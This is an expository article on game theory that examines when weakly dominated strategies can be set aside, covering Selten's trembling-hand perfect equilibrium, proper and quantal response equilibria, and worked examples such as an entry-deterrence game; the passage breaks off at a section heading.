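# Weakly dominated strategies and noise in execution: when they can be ignored

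## What weak dominance is and what it would mean to ignore it

In game theory, a strategy is weakly dominated if some other strategy open to the same player never does worse and sometimes does better. A player who is certain that the cases where the other strategy does better won't arise loses nothing by choosing the dominated one, so the standard solution of game theory, the Nash equilibrium, often allows it. A common reply appeals to noise: players sometimes carry out the wrong action, and if every action has even a tiny chance of happening, those cases can arise and the weakly dominated strategy is worse on average. The economist Reinhard Selten gave this reply its classic form in 1975. How far it goes depends on what the noise is like and on which of several things someone means by "ignoring" a strategy.

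### Games, payoffs and equilibrium

A game has players, a list of strategies for each player, and a payoff to each player for every combination of strategies. Payoffs are numbers that reflect the player's own preferences, whatever those are. A player may also randomise, say by showing heads 60% of the time and tails 40%. Game theorists call this a mixed strategy, and its expected payoff is the average of the possible payoffs, weighted by their probabilities. A player who is unsure what the others will do can assign probabilities to the others' strategies and work out expected payoffs in the same way. A best response is a strategy with the highest expected payoff given those probabilities.

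A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, such that no player would gain by changing only their own. The set is still an equilibrium if a player would do exactly as well with a different strategy.

### Strict and weak dominance

Write u(a, s) for a player's payoff from strategy a when the others play s. Then, for that player:

- a strictly dominates b if u(a, s) > u(b, s) for every s;
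- a weakly dominates b if u(a, s) ≥ u(b, s) for every s, and u(a, s) > u(b, s) for at least one s.

A strategy is called admissible if no other strategy weakly dominates it. Every strictly dominated strategy is also weakly dominated, so the dispute is only about strategies that are weakly but not strictly dominated.

The dominating strategy may be mixed. Suppose the opponent has two options, left and right. Strategy A gives 4 against left and 0 against right, B gives 0 and 4, and C gives 1 against either. Neither A nor B dominates C, since A does worse than C against right and B does worse against left. But tossing a fair coin to choose between A and B has an expected payoff of 2 against either option, so it strictly dominates C. If C gave 2 against left and 1 against right, the coin toss would dominate it only weakly.

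Bonanno (2015) opens an introductory textbook with a real example from the television game show *Golden Balls*. Two contestants each secretly choose "split" or "steal". If both split, each gets $50,000. If only one steals, that contestant gets $100,000 and the other gets nothing. If both steal, neither gets anything. For a contestant who cares only about their own winnings, stealing weakly dominates splitting, because it wins twice as much if the other contestant splits and makes no difference if the other steals. With two such contestants, it is a Nash equilibrium for one to split and the other to steal. The splitter gets nothing, but would also get nothing by switching to steal.

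Bonanno also points out that many people care about fairness. A contestant who would rather share the money than take all of it has different payoffs, and splitting may well be the better strategy under them. An observer who sees someone split therefore can't conclude that they played a weakly dominated strategy, because dominance depends on preferences and the observer usually sees only the money.

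Strict and weak dominance also differ in whether any belief about the other players can justify the dominated strategy. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015) explains, a strategy is strictly dominated exactly when no belief about the others makes it a best response. (The result assumes that players take the others' choices to be independent of their own.) A strategy that is only weakly dominated can be a best response, but only to a belief that gives probability zero to every case in which the dominating strategy does better. It is therefore never a best response to a belief with full support, meaning one that gives every action of the others a probability above zero.

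### The Safe/Exposed game

The smallest useful example has two players with two actions each. It comes from *Empirical equilibrium* (Velez and Brown, 2018), a study of which equilibria observed behaviour could plausibly approach. Row picks Safe or Exposed and Column picks Usual or Slip, names that replace the paper's letters. Each cell gives Row's payoff and then Column's.

| | Usual | Slip |
|---|---|---|
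| **Safe** | 2, 2 | 2, 1 |
| **Exposed** | 2, 3 | 0, 0 |

If Row plays Safe, Column gets 2 from Usual and 1 from Slip; if Row plays Exposed, Column gets 3 from Usual and 0 from Slip. Usual therefore strictly dominates Slip, and Column has no reason to choose Slip, whatever Column believes about Row. Row gets 2 from Safe whatever Column does. Exposed also gives Row 2 if Column plays Usual, but 0 if Column plays Slip. Safe therefore weakly dominates Exposed, but it does better only against Slip, which a sensible opponent never chooses on purpose.

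Column therefore plays Usual in every Nash equilibrium. Row is then indifferent between Safe and Exposed, and any mixture of the two, including Exposed with certainty, is part of an equilibrium. Row's choice still matters to Column. If Row plays Exposed with probability p, Column's expected payoff is 2 + p, which ranges from 2 to 3.

Now let q be the probability that Column ends up playing Slip, for whatever reason. Safe still gives Row 2, and Exposed gives 2(1 − q) on average, so Row loses an average of 2q by choosing Exposed. This loss is zero if q is zero and positive otherwise. If q is one in a hundred, the loss is 0.02. The argument from noise depends on the loss being above zero, but it will often be very small.

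### Why ties are common: the threat to fight

Ties like the one between Safe and Exposed are very common in games played over several moves, because game theorists define a strategy as a complete plan, with a choice for every point at which the player might have to move, including points that play never reaches. A player who might have to move at three points, with three, two and four choices, has 3 × 2 × 4 = 24 strategies, many of which may lead to the same events. Even a bad choice doesn't lower the player's payoff if play never reaches the point where it would be made.

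One reason Bonanno gives for defining strategies so wastefully is that a cautious player may want a plan that covers their own mistakes in carrying it out. Another is that a strategy can describe what an opponent expects the player to do, and those expectations matter even at points that play never reaches.

Some of these ties don't involve dominance. If a player's own first move rules out a later decision, two plans that differ only in that decision give the same payoff whatever the other players do, so neither dominates the other. Weak dominance arises when another player's move determines whether the bad part of a plan is ever carried out.

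The textbook case is a monopolist who threatens a newcomer. In Bonanno's version a potential entrant can stay out of an industry and earn $1 million elsewhere, while the incumbent goes on making $5 million. If the entrant comes in, the incumbent can fight a price war, which leaves both firms with zero profit, or accommodate, in which case each makes $2 million. In millions, with the entrant's payoff first:

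| | Fight if entered | Accommodate if entered |
|---|---|---|
| **Stay out** | 1, 5 | 1, 5 |
| **Enter** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Planning to fight is weakly dominated for the incumbent, because it makes no difference if the entrant stays out and costs the incumbent $2 million if the entrant comes in. Yet "stay out" together with "fight if entered" is a Nash equilibrium. An entrant that expects a fight stays out, since it gets 1 by staying out and 0 by entering. The incumbent then gets 5 without having to fight, so it has no reason to change its plan. In another equilibrium, the entrant enters and the incumbent accommodates.

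Bonanno would discard the equilibrium with the threat, because once the entrant is in, the incumbent has no wish to start the price war, and the entrant should foresee this. In the Safe/Exposed game, Column avoids Slip no matter what Row does, but here the entrant stays out *because of* the plan to fight. The weakly dominated strategy therefore brings about the situation in which it does the incumbent no harm. The threat doesn't have to be certain. If the incumbent would fight with probability f, entering yields 2(1 − f) on average, and staying out is at least as good whenever f is one half or more. An analyst who drops the strategy because it "makes no difference" to the incumbent changes the prediction from no entry to entry.

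### Four senses of "ignore"

Saying that weakly dominated strategies can be ignored may mean any of four things: that a player should not choose them, that an analyst may delete them once, that an analyst may keep deleting them until none is left, or that nobody will in fact play them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a broader distinction between prescriptive uses of a solution, which recommend what players should do, and predictive uses, which describe what they will do. Much of the confusion about weak dominance comes from switching between these uses without noticing.

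The most modest of these is the advice that Row should play Safe. If Column's behaviour is held fixed, following this advice can never hurt Row, even without noise, and any chance of a slip makes it good advice. But dominance compares strategies against the same behaviour by everyone else, so it doesn't cover cases where the others react to the kind of player they are facing. If the entrant can tell whether the incumbent has taken the advice to drop the threat, taking it may lower the incumbent's profit from $5 million to $2 million.

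An analyst who applies a single round of deletion removes every weakly dominated strategy from the original game and models only what remains. In the Safe/Exposed game, this fixes Column's payoff at 2, whereas the full set of equilibria allows anything up to 3. Velez and Brown note that, with few exceptions, proposals for narrowing down the Nash equilibria also reject any equilibrium in which someone plays a weakly dominated action with positive probability. They add that keeping implausible equilibria may make a worst-case analysis needlessly pessimistic. But an analyst who deletes behaviour that does occur will get a worst case that is too mild.

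Repeated deletion goes further, because a strategy that was not weakly dominated in the original game can become so once others have been deleted. Selten's chain-store game, an extension of the entry game, is an example. An incumbent has shops in two towns and faces a different potential entrant in each, one after the other. Fighting in the first town might now be profitable, because if it deters the second entrant, the incumbent makes 0 + 5 = $5 million, against 2 + 2 = $4 million from accommodating twice. A plan to fight first and accommodate later therefore survives the first round of deletion. That round removes plans to fight in the second town, where there is no later entrant to deter. With those plans gone, the second entrant does better to enter whatever happened earlier. Once that entry is certain, fighting in the first town is deleted too, because it earns $2 million in total where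 accommodating earns $4 million.

Each step looks reasonable, but the conclusion requires every player to reason about the deletions the others have made, which is much more than advising one player not to be careless. Bonanno accepts the reasoning for this game and says that capturing the intuition about reputation would require the players to have some uncertainty. *Uniform Proofs of Order Independence for Various Strategy Elimination Procedures* also explains that repeatedly deleting weakly dominated strategies can give different answers depending on the order of the deletions.

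The last sense is a prediction that the behaviour will not occur, which can be tested against evidence. Velez and Brown report that experiments keep finding weakly dominated play, and that the evidence is especially solid for mechanisms designed to give everyone a dominant strategy. Their alternative assumes only that, given what the others are doing, a player uses an action with a higher expected payoff more often than one with a lower expected payoff. An equilibrium counts as plausible if such behaviour can come arbitrarily close to it. In the Safe/Exposed game, this requires Row to play Safe at least half the time. An even split between Safe and Exposed meets that condition and gives Column a payoff of 2.5.

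Noise can support one of these claims while leaving another unsupported, or even count against it. Suppose each player has a one in a hundred chance of carrying out the wrong action. Row then has a definite reason to aim for Safe, worth 0.02 per play, so the advice holds. But the forecast that Exposed will never occur is false, because a Row who always aims for Safe still plays Exposed by mistake one time in a hundred. If people also pay little attention to a difference of 0.02, Exposed could occur far more often.

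## The argument from mistakes

Row's average loss of 2q from playing Exposed is one instance of a general result. The argument behind it has three premises:

1. Every action open to the other players has some chance of happening, even if nobody intends it.
2. The player who is choosing takes that chance into account.
3. That player picks the strategy with the highest expected payoff, however small the margin.

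If all three hold, nobody chooses a weakly dominated strategy on purpose.

The proof takes one line. Suppose a weakly dominates b, and let s* be a combination of the others' actions against which a pays more, by an amount d. If s* has probability e, then

expected payoff of a − expected payoff of b = Σ P(s) × [u(a, s) − u(b, s)] ≥ e × d > 0,

where the sum runs over every combination s and P(s) is its probability. The case s* contributes e × d, and no other case contributes less than zero, because a never does worse than b. In the Safe/Exposed game d is 2 and Slip is the only case that counts, so Safe is better by exactly 2e.

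The proof doesn't require e to be large or different mistakes to be equally likely. It also works when several players might err, but e is then the probability of the whole combination of mistakes. If Row suffers only when two opponents err at once, and each errs independently one time in a thousand, e is one in a million.

The argument fails if any of its premises is false. If Column's machine has no button for Slip, e is zero and Row is indifferent again. A Row who has never thought about slips behaves as though e were zero, whatever its true value. A Row who ignores payoff differences below 0.01 ignores the advantage of Safe once e falls below 0.005.

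### Selten's perfect equilibrium

So far the argument only advises one player. Selten turned it into a test for whole equilibria, in which everybody errs and everybody allows for everybody else's errors. For a game written as a table, the test works like this:

1. Attach a small minimum probability, above zero, to every strategy of every player. Players may mix their strategies as they like, but they can't go below the minimums. This is the perturbed game, and the minimums are the trembles.
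2. Find a Nash equilibrium of the perturbed game. In it, each player gives a strategy more than its minimum only if the strategy is a best response to what the others do, trembles included.
3. Shrink all the minimums towards zero and follow the equilibria as they change. If they approach some set of strategies, that set is a perfect equilibrium.

The minimums may differ between players and between strategies, and an equilibrium passes if at least one way of shrinking them leads to it.

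If every minimum probability in the Safe/Exposed game is e, Column always prefers Usual and so plays Slip with probability e. Row's expected payoff is then 2e higher from Safe than from Exposed, so Row plays Exposed with probability e. This is the perturbed game's only equilibrium, and it approaches Safe and Usual as e shrinks to zero. This rules out the other Nash equilibria, in which Row deliberately plays Exposed some or all of the time.

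The same argument rules out the threat to fight in the entry game. An entrant that means to stay out now enters by mistake with probability e, so planning to accommodate is worth 2e million dollars more to the incumbent than planning to fight. The incumbent therefore fights with only the minimum probability. An entrant that foresees this expects 2(1 − e) from entering and 1 from staying out, so it enters. The size of e doesn't affect this reasoning, provided that the incumbent responds to a difference of 2e million dollars, which is two dollars if e is one in a million.

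Selten already had a way to remove that threat. In the 1960s he had proposed that a solution should also be an equilibrium in every part of the game that forms a game of its own, such as the incumbent's decision after entry. This requirement doesn't help with Exposed, because Row and Column move at the same time and the game has no smaller part to examine. In *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games*, the 1975 paper that introduced trembles, Selten renamed the old idea "subgame perfect" and proved that every perfect equilibrium in the new sense is also subgame perfect. He also proved that every finite game in which players remember what they knew and did earlier has at least one perfect equilibrium.

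For games with several moves, Selten applied the trembles to what he called the agent normal form, a table in which each of a player's decision points belongs to a separate agent with that player's payoffs. Players then have to allow for their own later mistakes as well as other people's, which can make a weakly dominated strategy attractive. Suppose Ann can do a job herself or hand it to Bob, and both get 1 if it is done right and 0 otherwise. Handing it over is weakly dominated by doing it herself and getting it right, which gives her 1 whatever Bob does. But if Ann would make a mistake 2% of the time and Bob 1%, handing it over gives her 0.99 on average and keeping it gives her 0.98. Blume and Meier (2019) state in *Perfect Quasi-Perfect Equilibrium* that, in general, perfect equilibria are admissible if the trembles apply to a table of whole strategies, but may not be if they apply to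 separate moves.

Very large sets of actions cause another difficulty. If a firm can set any price between 0 and 1, no probability distribution gives every price a positive probability. *A general definition of perfect equilibrium* (Flesch, Kops and colleagues, 2025) extends Selten's idea to such games by requiring robustness against every type of mistake that a strategy in the game can represent. For finite games, this definition agrees with Selten's. In the wider class, the paper shows that, under a mild condition, perfect equilibrium strategies are limits of undominated strategies, which is a little weaker than being undominated. For example, a shop that competes on price never earns anything by selling at cost, so a slightly higher price weakly dominates it. But prices above cost and arbitrarily close to it can be undominated, so selling at cost can still be a limit of undominated strategies.

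### Two players, three players and a crowd

In a finite two-player game, the perfect equilibria (with trembles on whole strategies) are exactly the Nash equilibria in which neither player uses a weakly dominated strategy. The one-line proof gives one direction. A weakly dominated strategy is never a best response to an opponent who plays every strategy with positive probability, so no perfect equilibrium uses one.

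For the other half, suppose both players' strategies in a Nash equilibrium are admissible. By a standard theorem, an admissible strategy is a best response to at least one full-support belief about the others' play. Row has only one opponent, so that belief is itself a mixed strategy that Column could play. Suppose Column plays the equilibrium strategy with probability 1 − t and this full-support strategy with probability t. Row's strategy is a best response to each, so it is a best response to the mixture. Doing the same for Column's strategy and letting t shrink to zero gives the trembles that the definition requires.

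With two opponents the last part of the proof breaks down. A belief about two people can link their actions, for instance by making it likely that they slip together, but independent trembles can't. Suppose Row has two opponents, each with a usual action that is strictly better for them than slipping. Row chooses between two plans, which pay Row as follows:

| | Neither slips | Exactly one slips | Both slip |
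|---|---|---|---|
| **Plan A** | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| **Plan B** | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Neither plan weakly dominates the other, so Plan B and the two opponents' usual actions form a Nash equilibrium without weakly dominated strategies. But if each opponent slips independently with probability t, exactly one slips with probability 2t(1 − t) and both slip with probability t². Plan A is then better by 2t − 3t², which is 0.0197 when t is 0.01. Unequal slip probabilities don't change the result once both are small. Plan B is therefore not part of any perfect equilibrium, although it is admissible. It would be the better plan if the opponents usually slipped together, for example because both rely on the same faulty clock.

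In a very large crowd, independent trembles can instead rule out too little. *Robust perfect equilibrium in large games* (Chen, Qiao and colleagues, 2021) describes drivers who choose between two roads. The highway always takes half an hour. The narrow road takes half an hour if no more than half of the drivers use it, and longer if more do. The highway therefore weakly dominates the narrow road, yet there is an equilibrium in which the drivers split evenly. Suppose each driver independently takes the unintended road with the same small probability. In a crowd so large that no single driver affects the split, the mistakes in the two directions cancel exactly and the split remains even. The narrow road is still a best response, because the probability that more than half of the drivers use it is zero.

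Chen and colleagues respond by adding errors in the overall traffic flow, which do rule out the narrow road. With a finite number of drivers, the cancelling isn't exact, so ordinary mistakes are enough to break the tie, though only by a small margin. If 10,000 drivers each take the wrong road one time in a hundred, the number on the narrow road typically differs from 5,000 by about ten. This adds an average delay of about a second and a half to the narrow road.

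### Caution without slips

Row can have a reason to avoid Exposed even without expecting errors in execution. Row may have misjudged Column's payoffs or overestimated how carefully Column thinks, and in either case Column might choose Slip on purpose. This justification for admissibility is older than Selten's. In their 1957 book *Games and Decisions*, R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa discussed admissibility as a requirement for sensible choice by someone who doesn't know the state of the world. In 1986 Elon Kohlberg and Jean-François Mertens, who proposed a stricter successor to perfect equilibrium, also required admissibility as a principle of good decision-making in its own right.

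In *Common Reasoning About Admissibility*, Bicchieri and Schulte (1996) derive admissibility from two principles. The first is Leonard Savage's sure-thing principle, which implies that a person should prefer an option that is at least as good as another in every case and better in some case to which they give a positive probability. The second is strict coherence, which requires players to give a positive probability to every strategy of every other player when they start to deliberate. Ordinary coherence, which allows zero probabilities, rules out only strictly dominated strategies.

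The calculation is the same as before, except that e is now the chance that Column wants to play Slip. A long record of Column never pressing the wrong button makes an accidental slip less likely, but it may do little to show what Column would choose on purpose if Row has misread the situation. The chance can also be much larger. If Row thinks there is a 5% chance of having got Column's payoffs wrong in a way that would make Column choose Slip, Safe is worth 0.1 more than Exposed, fifty times its advantage when Column slips by accident one time in a thousand.

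Caution also differs from independent slips in that it can justify Plan B. Row might reasonably think that if one opponent turns out to have unexpected preferences, the other probably does too, because the two work for the same firm. If a player's doubts about different opponents can be connected in any way, the strategies that some cautious player could choose are exactly the admissible ones, for any number of players.

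*Robustness to Strategic Uncertainty* (Andersson, Argenton and Weibull, 2012) uses this kind of doubt to test equilibria in games with a continuum of strategies. Each player is unsure what another will choose, and the doubt is spread so that no single strategy has positive probability. The test doesn't require players to make errors in execution. An equilibrium passes if it is the limit of optimal play as the doubt vanishes.

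Caution needs its own justification, because strict coherence is an assumption about what Row believes. Slip is strictly dominated, so if Row is certain of Column's payoffs and rationality, Row has no obvious reason to give Slip any probability. Some theorists try to reconcile caution with this certainty by treating Slip as infinitely less likely than Usual without ruling it out, but the expected advantage of caution is then smaller than any positive real number.

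### How small the advantage is

Suppose Column slips one time in a thousand. Safe is then better than Exposed by 0.002, in a game where Row's usual payoff is 2. Exposed may have some attraction that the table leaves out: it may be the habit, take less effort, or bring a small benefit on the side. Call that attraction c. Row now does better to aim for Exposed whenever

c > 2e.

If c is zero or negative, Row has no reason to choose Exposed. The possibility of a slip therefore changes Row's decision only if c is between 0 and 2e, and this range narrows as Column becomes more reliable. If Column also takes more care to avoid more serious mistakes, e may be smaller still.

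Selten's definition lets e go to zero while holding c at exactly zero. Keeping c at a small positive value as e goes to zero gives the opposite answer, because Exposed becomes the better choice once 2e falls below c. Row's choice depends on whether 2e is larger than c, so calling both quantities "negligible" doesn't settle it.

Repeating the game doesn't strengthen the case for Safe if the attraction of Exposed also recurs. Over a million rounds, Safe gains 2,000 from Column's slips, but a c of 0.003 per round gains Exposed 3,000. Repetition does help if the obstacle occurs only once, such as the effort of working out that Safe is better. If that effort is equivalent to losing 1 unit of payoff, Safe's gain of 0.002 per round makes up for it after 500 rounds. So a player who meets the same decision often has much more reason to get it right than one who meets it once.

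The argument from mistakes is also stronger when the stakes are high. The general bound on the expected loss was e × d, which is small when d is 2. But if Row plays the weakly dominated strategy and would lose 10,000 when Column slips, one slip in a thousand gives an expected loss of 10 per round, and few habits would outweigh that. The objection from size depends on the product of probability and loss being small, so it fails when a weakly dominated strategy risks a large enough loss.

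### Small doubts about payoffs

An analyst who wants to reject the equilibrium with Exposed must therefore know Row's payoffs very precisely. In *On the Robustness of Equilibrium Refinements*, Fudenberg, Kreps and Levine (1987) ask which equilibria an analyst can safely reject if the model is only approximately right. They call an equilibrium strict if each player's strategy is the only best response to the others' (apart from strategies that never make any difference to anybody's payoff). A strict equilibrium passes all the standard tests. An equilibrium is *near strict* if it is the limit of strict equilibria in games that get ever closer to the original, and they argue that an analyst should hesitate to reject one.

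If every entry in the payoff table may change a little, every Nash equilibrium without randomising is near strict, because adding a small amount to each player's payoff at the equilibrium outcome makes the equilibrium strict. In the Safe/Exposed game, if Row's payoff from Exposed against Usual rises from 2 to 2 + c, Exposed becomes Row's only best response to Usual, however small c is. If Column also slips with probability e, Row's expected payoff from Exposed is (1 − e)(2 + c), which is more than 2 whenever c is above 2e/(1 − e). This threshold is slightly higher than the previous one because Row now gets c only when Column doesn't slip.

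This treatment does not work for the entry game. If the entrant stays out, the outcome is the same whether the incumbent planned to fight or to accommodate, so changing that outcome's payoff cannot favour one plan over the other. Fudenberg and colleagues confirm that in a game with this structure, small changes to the payoffs from outcomes never make the threat to fight strictly optimal.

A small doubt about which game the players are in can justify the threat. Suppose there is a tiny chance that circumstances are unusual, so that a price war would suit the incumbent and entering would suit the entrant even if a war followed. Only the entrant knows whether this is so, and it enters only if circumstances are unusual. An incumbent that sees an entry therefore concludes that circumstances are almost certainly unusual, and fights. Its plan to fight is now strictly best, however small the initial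 chance was. Fudenberg and colleagues prove that doubts of this general kind can support any Nash equilibrium in which no player randomises.

Their result is less permissive if each player's private information concerns only that player's own payoffs and is independent of what the others know. An incumbent that knows its own payoffs learns nothing about them from the entrant's move, so the threat fails again. Under this restriction, an equilibrium is near strict if every player's strategy is the only best response to some sequence of shrinking independent trembles. The proof replaces each tremble to an action with a small chance that the player has unusual payoffs that make that action dominant. This supports the argument from mistakes in one respect, because a small chance that Column really prefers Slip has the same effect as a small chance that Column plays it by mistake.

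But even under the restriction, some weakly dominated strategies remain. Fudenberg and colleagues give an example in which two players each choose L or R. Both get 1 if both choose L, and otherwise both get nothing. R is weakly dominated, and the only perfect equilibrium is for both to choose L. But if both get a tiny positive payoff c when both choose R, then both choosing R is a strict equilibrium. When each player errs with probability t, a player who expects the other to aim for R gets t on average from L and (1 − t)c from R. So R is better if c is greater than t/(1 − t), and the outcome again depends on which of two small numbers is larger.

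These results show which equilibria are unsafe to reject, but not that any of them is likely. The payoff changes in the proofs are chosen to favour the equilibrium in question, and an equally small change could make R slightly worse. An analyst who doesn't know in which direction the payoffs are off has a reason to keep considering both equilibria, but little reason to expect players to choose R.

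### Nearly optimal play

One can suppose that players maximise their payoffs slightly imperfectly, rather than doubt the payoffs themselves. Game theorists call a set of strategies an ε-equilibrium if no player could gain more than ε by changing only their own strategy. In *Epsilon-equilibria of perturbed games*, Jackson, Rodríguez and Tan (2012) prove that for any equilibrium of a game, and any sequence of perturbed games that approaches that game, the perturbed games have ε-equilibria that approach the chosen equilibrium. They conclude that arguments that select equilibria by perturbing a game are not robust to slight departures from best replies.

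In the Safe/Exposed game, when Column slips with probability e, a Row who aims for Exposed loses 2e. Exposed is therefore part of an ε-equilibrium for any ε of at least 2e, so the tolerance for small losses that Row needs shrinks with e. Trembles eliminate Exposed only if Row's tolerance vanishes faster than Column's errors.

A blog post on the result, *Can we use epsilon equilibrium as a refinement tool?*, points out that if ε-equilibria approach some set of strategies as ε shrinks, that set is still an equilibrium of the original game. So the theorem restores only equilibria that trembles had removed. Slip remains excluded, because choosing it lowers Column's payoff by at least 1 whatever Row does.

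In their main theorem, Jackson and colleagues measure the loss before the players receive any private information, which allows a player to do badly in situations that are unlikely to arise. They obtain a stronger version if the players' beliefs in the perturbed games approach the original beliefs in a strong enough sense. In that version, almost every type of player is close to a best response given what they know.

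The timing of the assessment is especially important in games with several moves. In the entry game, planning to fight costs the incumbent only 2e million dollars on average when assessed at the outset, which is very little. But once the entrant has come in, carrying out the plan costs the full 2 million. *Contemporaneous Perfect Epsilon-Equilibria* (Mailath, Postlewaite and Samuelson, 2003) studies a stricter standard that requires each action to be nearly optimal when the player takes it, after every possible history. An incumbent who fights falls far short of that standard. Row has no such later decision, because Row chooses before finding out whether Column has slipped. A tolerance for small losses can therefore justify Exposed under either standard, but it justifies the threat to fight only if the incumbent can't reconsider after entry.

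Mailath and colleagues also connect this tolerance with doubts about payoffs. Strategies without randomising are nearly optimal at every moment if and only if they are exactly optimal at every moment in some game with nearly the same payoffs. A player with a slight habit is therefore, in effect, equivalent to a player with slightly different payoffs.

### The reply on behalf of exact optimisation

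Defenders of perfect equilibrium can accept all these calculations. Their theory describes players who maximise exactly, in a game whose payoffs already include everything the players care about. If Row enjoys playing Exposed, or finds Safe tiring, that belongs in the table. With c included, Exposed gives Row a higher payoff than Safe against Usual, so it is no longer weakly dominated and the theorem doesn't apply to it. On this view, the critics have changed the game and then shown that the new game has a different solution.

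This is a correct defence of the theorem, but it leaves more work for anyone applying it. To use the theorem against Exposed when e is 0.001, an analyst must know that no omitted habit, cost or benefit is worth more than 0.002 to Row, a tenth of one percent of Row's usual payoff. Few observers of real people could claim to know this.

The defence is more convincing for some ties than for others. Safe and Exposed lead to different outcomes that happen to be worth 2 each to Row, so any small change in the value of either outcome breaks the tie. The incumbent's two plans tie because they lead to the same outcome when nobody enters, so a mistake about the value of that outcome affects both plans equally. An omitted benefit could break that tie in favour of fighting only if it came from holding the plan itself or from what happens after entry. A benefit that came after entry would have to be worth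 more than $2 million to the incumbent at that point, however rare entry is.

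## Which kinds of mistake the argument needs

Selten did not specify what causes mistakes. In his survey *Refinements of Nash equilibrium*, Eric van Damme (1991) describes them as "momentary insanity", during which some unspecified psychological mechanism picks the action. The rest of the time, the player responds exactly to everything, including everyone's chance of making a mistake.

The details of how mistakes arise hardly matter for weak dominance, because Safe is better than Exposed at every positive probability of Slip. They matter more for most other choices. Suppose Column can slip to the left or to the right, and Row can guard against only one of these. Row should guard the side where slips are likelier, but Selten's definition allows either choice, because it requires an equilibrium to survive only one sequence of shrinking trembles. A test that required survival under every sequence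 would rule out every equilibrium in this game, because whichever side Row guards, some sequences make slips likelier on the other. Kim (2014), in *Refinements of Perfect Equilibria*, compares such demanding tests with intermediate ones, which admit only trembles with a chosen property.

### Costlier mistakes as rarer mistakes

The best-known intermediate test is proper equilibrium, which Roger Myerson introduced in 1978. A game that Velez and Brown adapted from one of Myerson's illustrates the test's purpose. Two players each choose Bold, Neutral or Harmful. The game is symmetric, so the table gives only the row player's payoffs. The number c is positive.

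| | Other plays Bold | Other plays Neutral | Other plays Harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Bold** | 1 | 0 | −7 − c |
| **Neutral** | 0 | 0 | −7 |
| **Harmful** | −7 − c | −7 | −7 |

Neutral weakly dominates Harmful. If Harmful did not exist, Bold would weakly dominate Neutral, and the only perfect equilibrium would be for both to play Bold. But Harmful makes Neutral admissible, because Neutral loses less against it. Bold is now better than Neutral by

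P(other plays Bold) − c × P(other plays Harmful).

Both players choosing Neutral is therefore a perfect equilibrium, supported by trembles in which slips to Harmful are common enough relative to slips to Bold. If c is 2, more than one slip to Harmful for every two to Bold is enough. Adding a weakly dominated action has changed the prediction, although nobody plays that action on purpose.

Such trembles are odd because a player who aims for Neutral loses almost nothing by slipping to Bold but about 7 by slipping to Harmful, and would presumably take more care to avoid the second slip. Myerson, in *Refinements of the Nash equilibrium concept*, turned this into a definition. For a small positive number ε, it considers full-support strategies in which any action with a lower expected payoff than another has at most ε times the other's probability. A proper equilibrium is a limit of such strategies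 as ε shrinks to zero. Near the equilibrium in which both play Neutral, slips to Harmful must be at most ε times as common as slips to Bold. Once ε is below 1/c, Bold is better than Neutral, so the equilibrium is not proper.

Every finite game has a proper equilibrium. Every proper equilibrium is perfect, so it also excludes weakly dominated strategies. In the Safe/Exposed game, Slip has a small positive probability, so Exposed gives Row a slightly lower payoff than Safe, and Row may play Exposed at most ε times as often as Safe.

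Myerson's condition depends on the order of the payoffs, not on the size of the difference between them. If ε is one in a thousand, Row plays Exposed at most a thousandth as often as Safe, even if Exposed yields only a billionth of a unit less on average. *Fall back proper equilibrium* (2017) objects that the story behind proper equilibrium gives no reason why severe mistakes should be so much rarer than harmless ones. If the reason is that players take more care when more is at stake, they would presumably take very little care to avoid losing a billionth of a unit.

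### Mistakes that depend smoothly on their cost

Psychologists found a more gradual pattern when they asked people to compare the intensity of two lights or two sounds. The answers tended to follow the actual difference, but with some randomness when the difference was small (Goeree, Holt and Palfrey, *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science*, 2018). Economists apply the same idea to differences in expected payoff.

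The most common version is the logit response. A player chooses each action with a probability proportional to

exp(λ × expected payoff of the action),

where λ is the player's precision. At precision zero all actions are equally likely, and at very high precision the player nearly always picks the best one. With two actions, the odds of the worse one against the better one are exp(−λ × gap), where the gap is the difference in expected payoff. At precision 1 these odds are 0.37 for a gap of 1 and 0.99 for a gap of 0.01. The player usually avoids the large loss but is almost indifferent to the small one.

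McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, built this behaviour into an equilibrium. In a quantal response equilibrium, each player has correct beliefs about how likely the others are to choose each action, noise included, but responds noisily to those beliefs. McKelvey and Palfrey proved that such equilibria exist and that, with logit responses, they approach Nash equilibria as the noise disappears.

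In the Safe/Exposed game, let p be the probability of Exposed and q the probability of Slip. Row loses 2q on average by playing Exposed. Column gets 2 + p from Usual and 1 − p from Slip, so Column loses 1 + 2p by slipping. If both players have precision λ, the odds are

Exposed against Safe: exp(−2λq)

Slip against Usual: exp(−λ(1 + 2p)).

Solving the two conditions together gives the following equilibria:

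| Precision λ | Probability of Slip | Row's average loss from Exposed | Probability of Exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.283 | 0.566 | 0.430 |
| 1 | 0.134 | 0.268 | 0.433 |
| 2 | 0.019 | 0.039 | 0.481 |
| 5 | 0.00005 | 0.0001 | 0.500 |

Raising precision doesn't eliminate Exposed. Its probability starts at one half when precision is zero, dips to about 0.425 when precision is near 0.7, and climbs back towards one half because Column's precision rises too. A slip lowers Column's payoff by at least 1, so q is below exp(−λ). The exponent in Row's odds is therefore smaller than 2λ × exp(−λ), which goes to zero as λ grows. Row becomes more sensitive to losses, but the loss from Exposed shrinks much faster than Row's sensitivity grows.

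In Selten's and Myerson's models, as in the logit model, the opponent slips less and less often. But Row responds fully to any payoff gap above zero in their models, while a logit Row responds less as the gap narrows. If Row's precision could rise without limit while Column's stayed fixed, the probability of Row playing Exposed would fall to zero in the logit model as well.

It would also vanish if Column's slips had a cause that being more careful couldn't remove, such as a button that sticks one time in a thousand. But Row would need a precision of about 2,300 to play Exposed only 1% of the time, whereas a precision of 4.6 is enough to limit a mistake that lowers the payoff by 1 unit to the same rate.

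Higher stakes deter Row from playing Exposed only up to a point. Suppose Row loses 10,000 instead of 2 when Row plays Exposed and Column plays Slip. At precision 5, Row practically never plays Exposed. At precision 10, Row again plays Exposed about half the time, because Column slips only about twice in a billion plays.

### Weakly dominated strategies that smooth noise does remove

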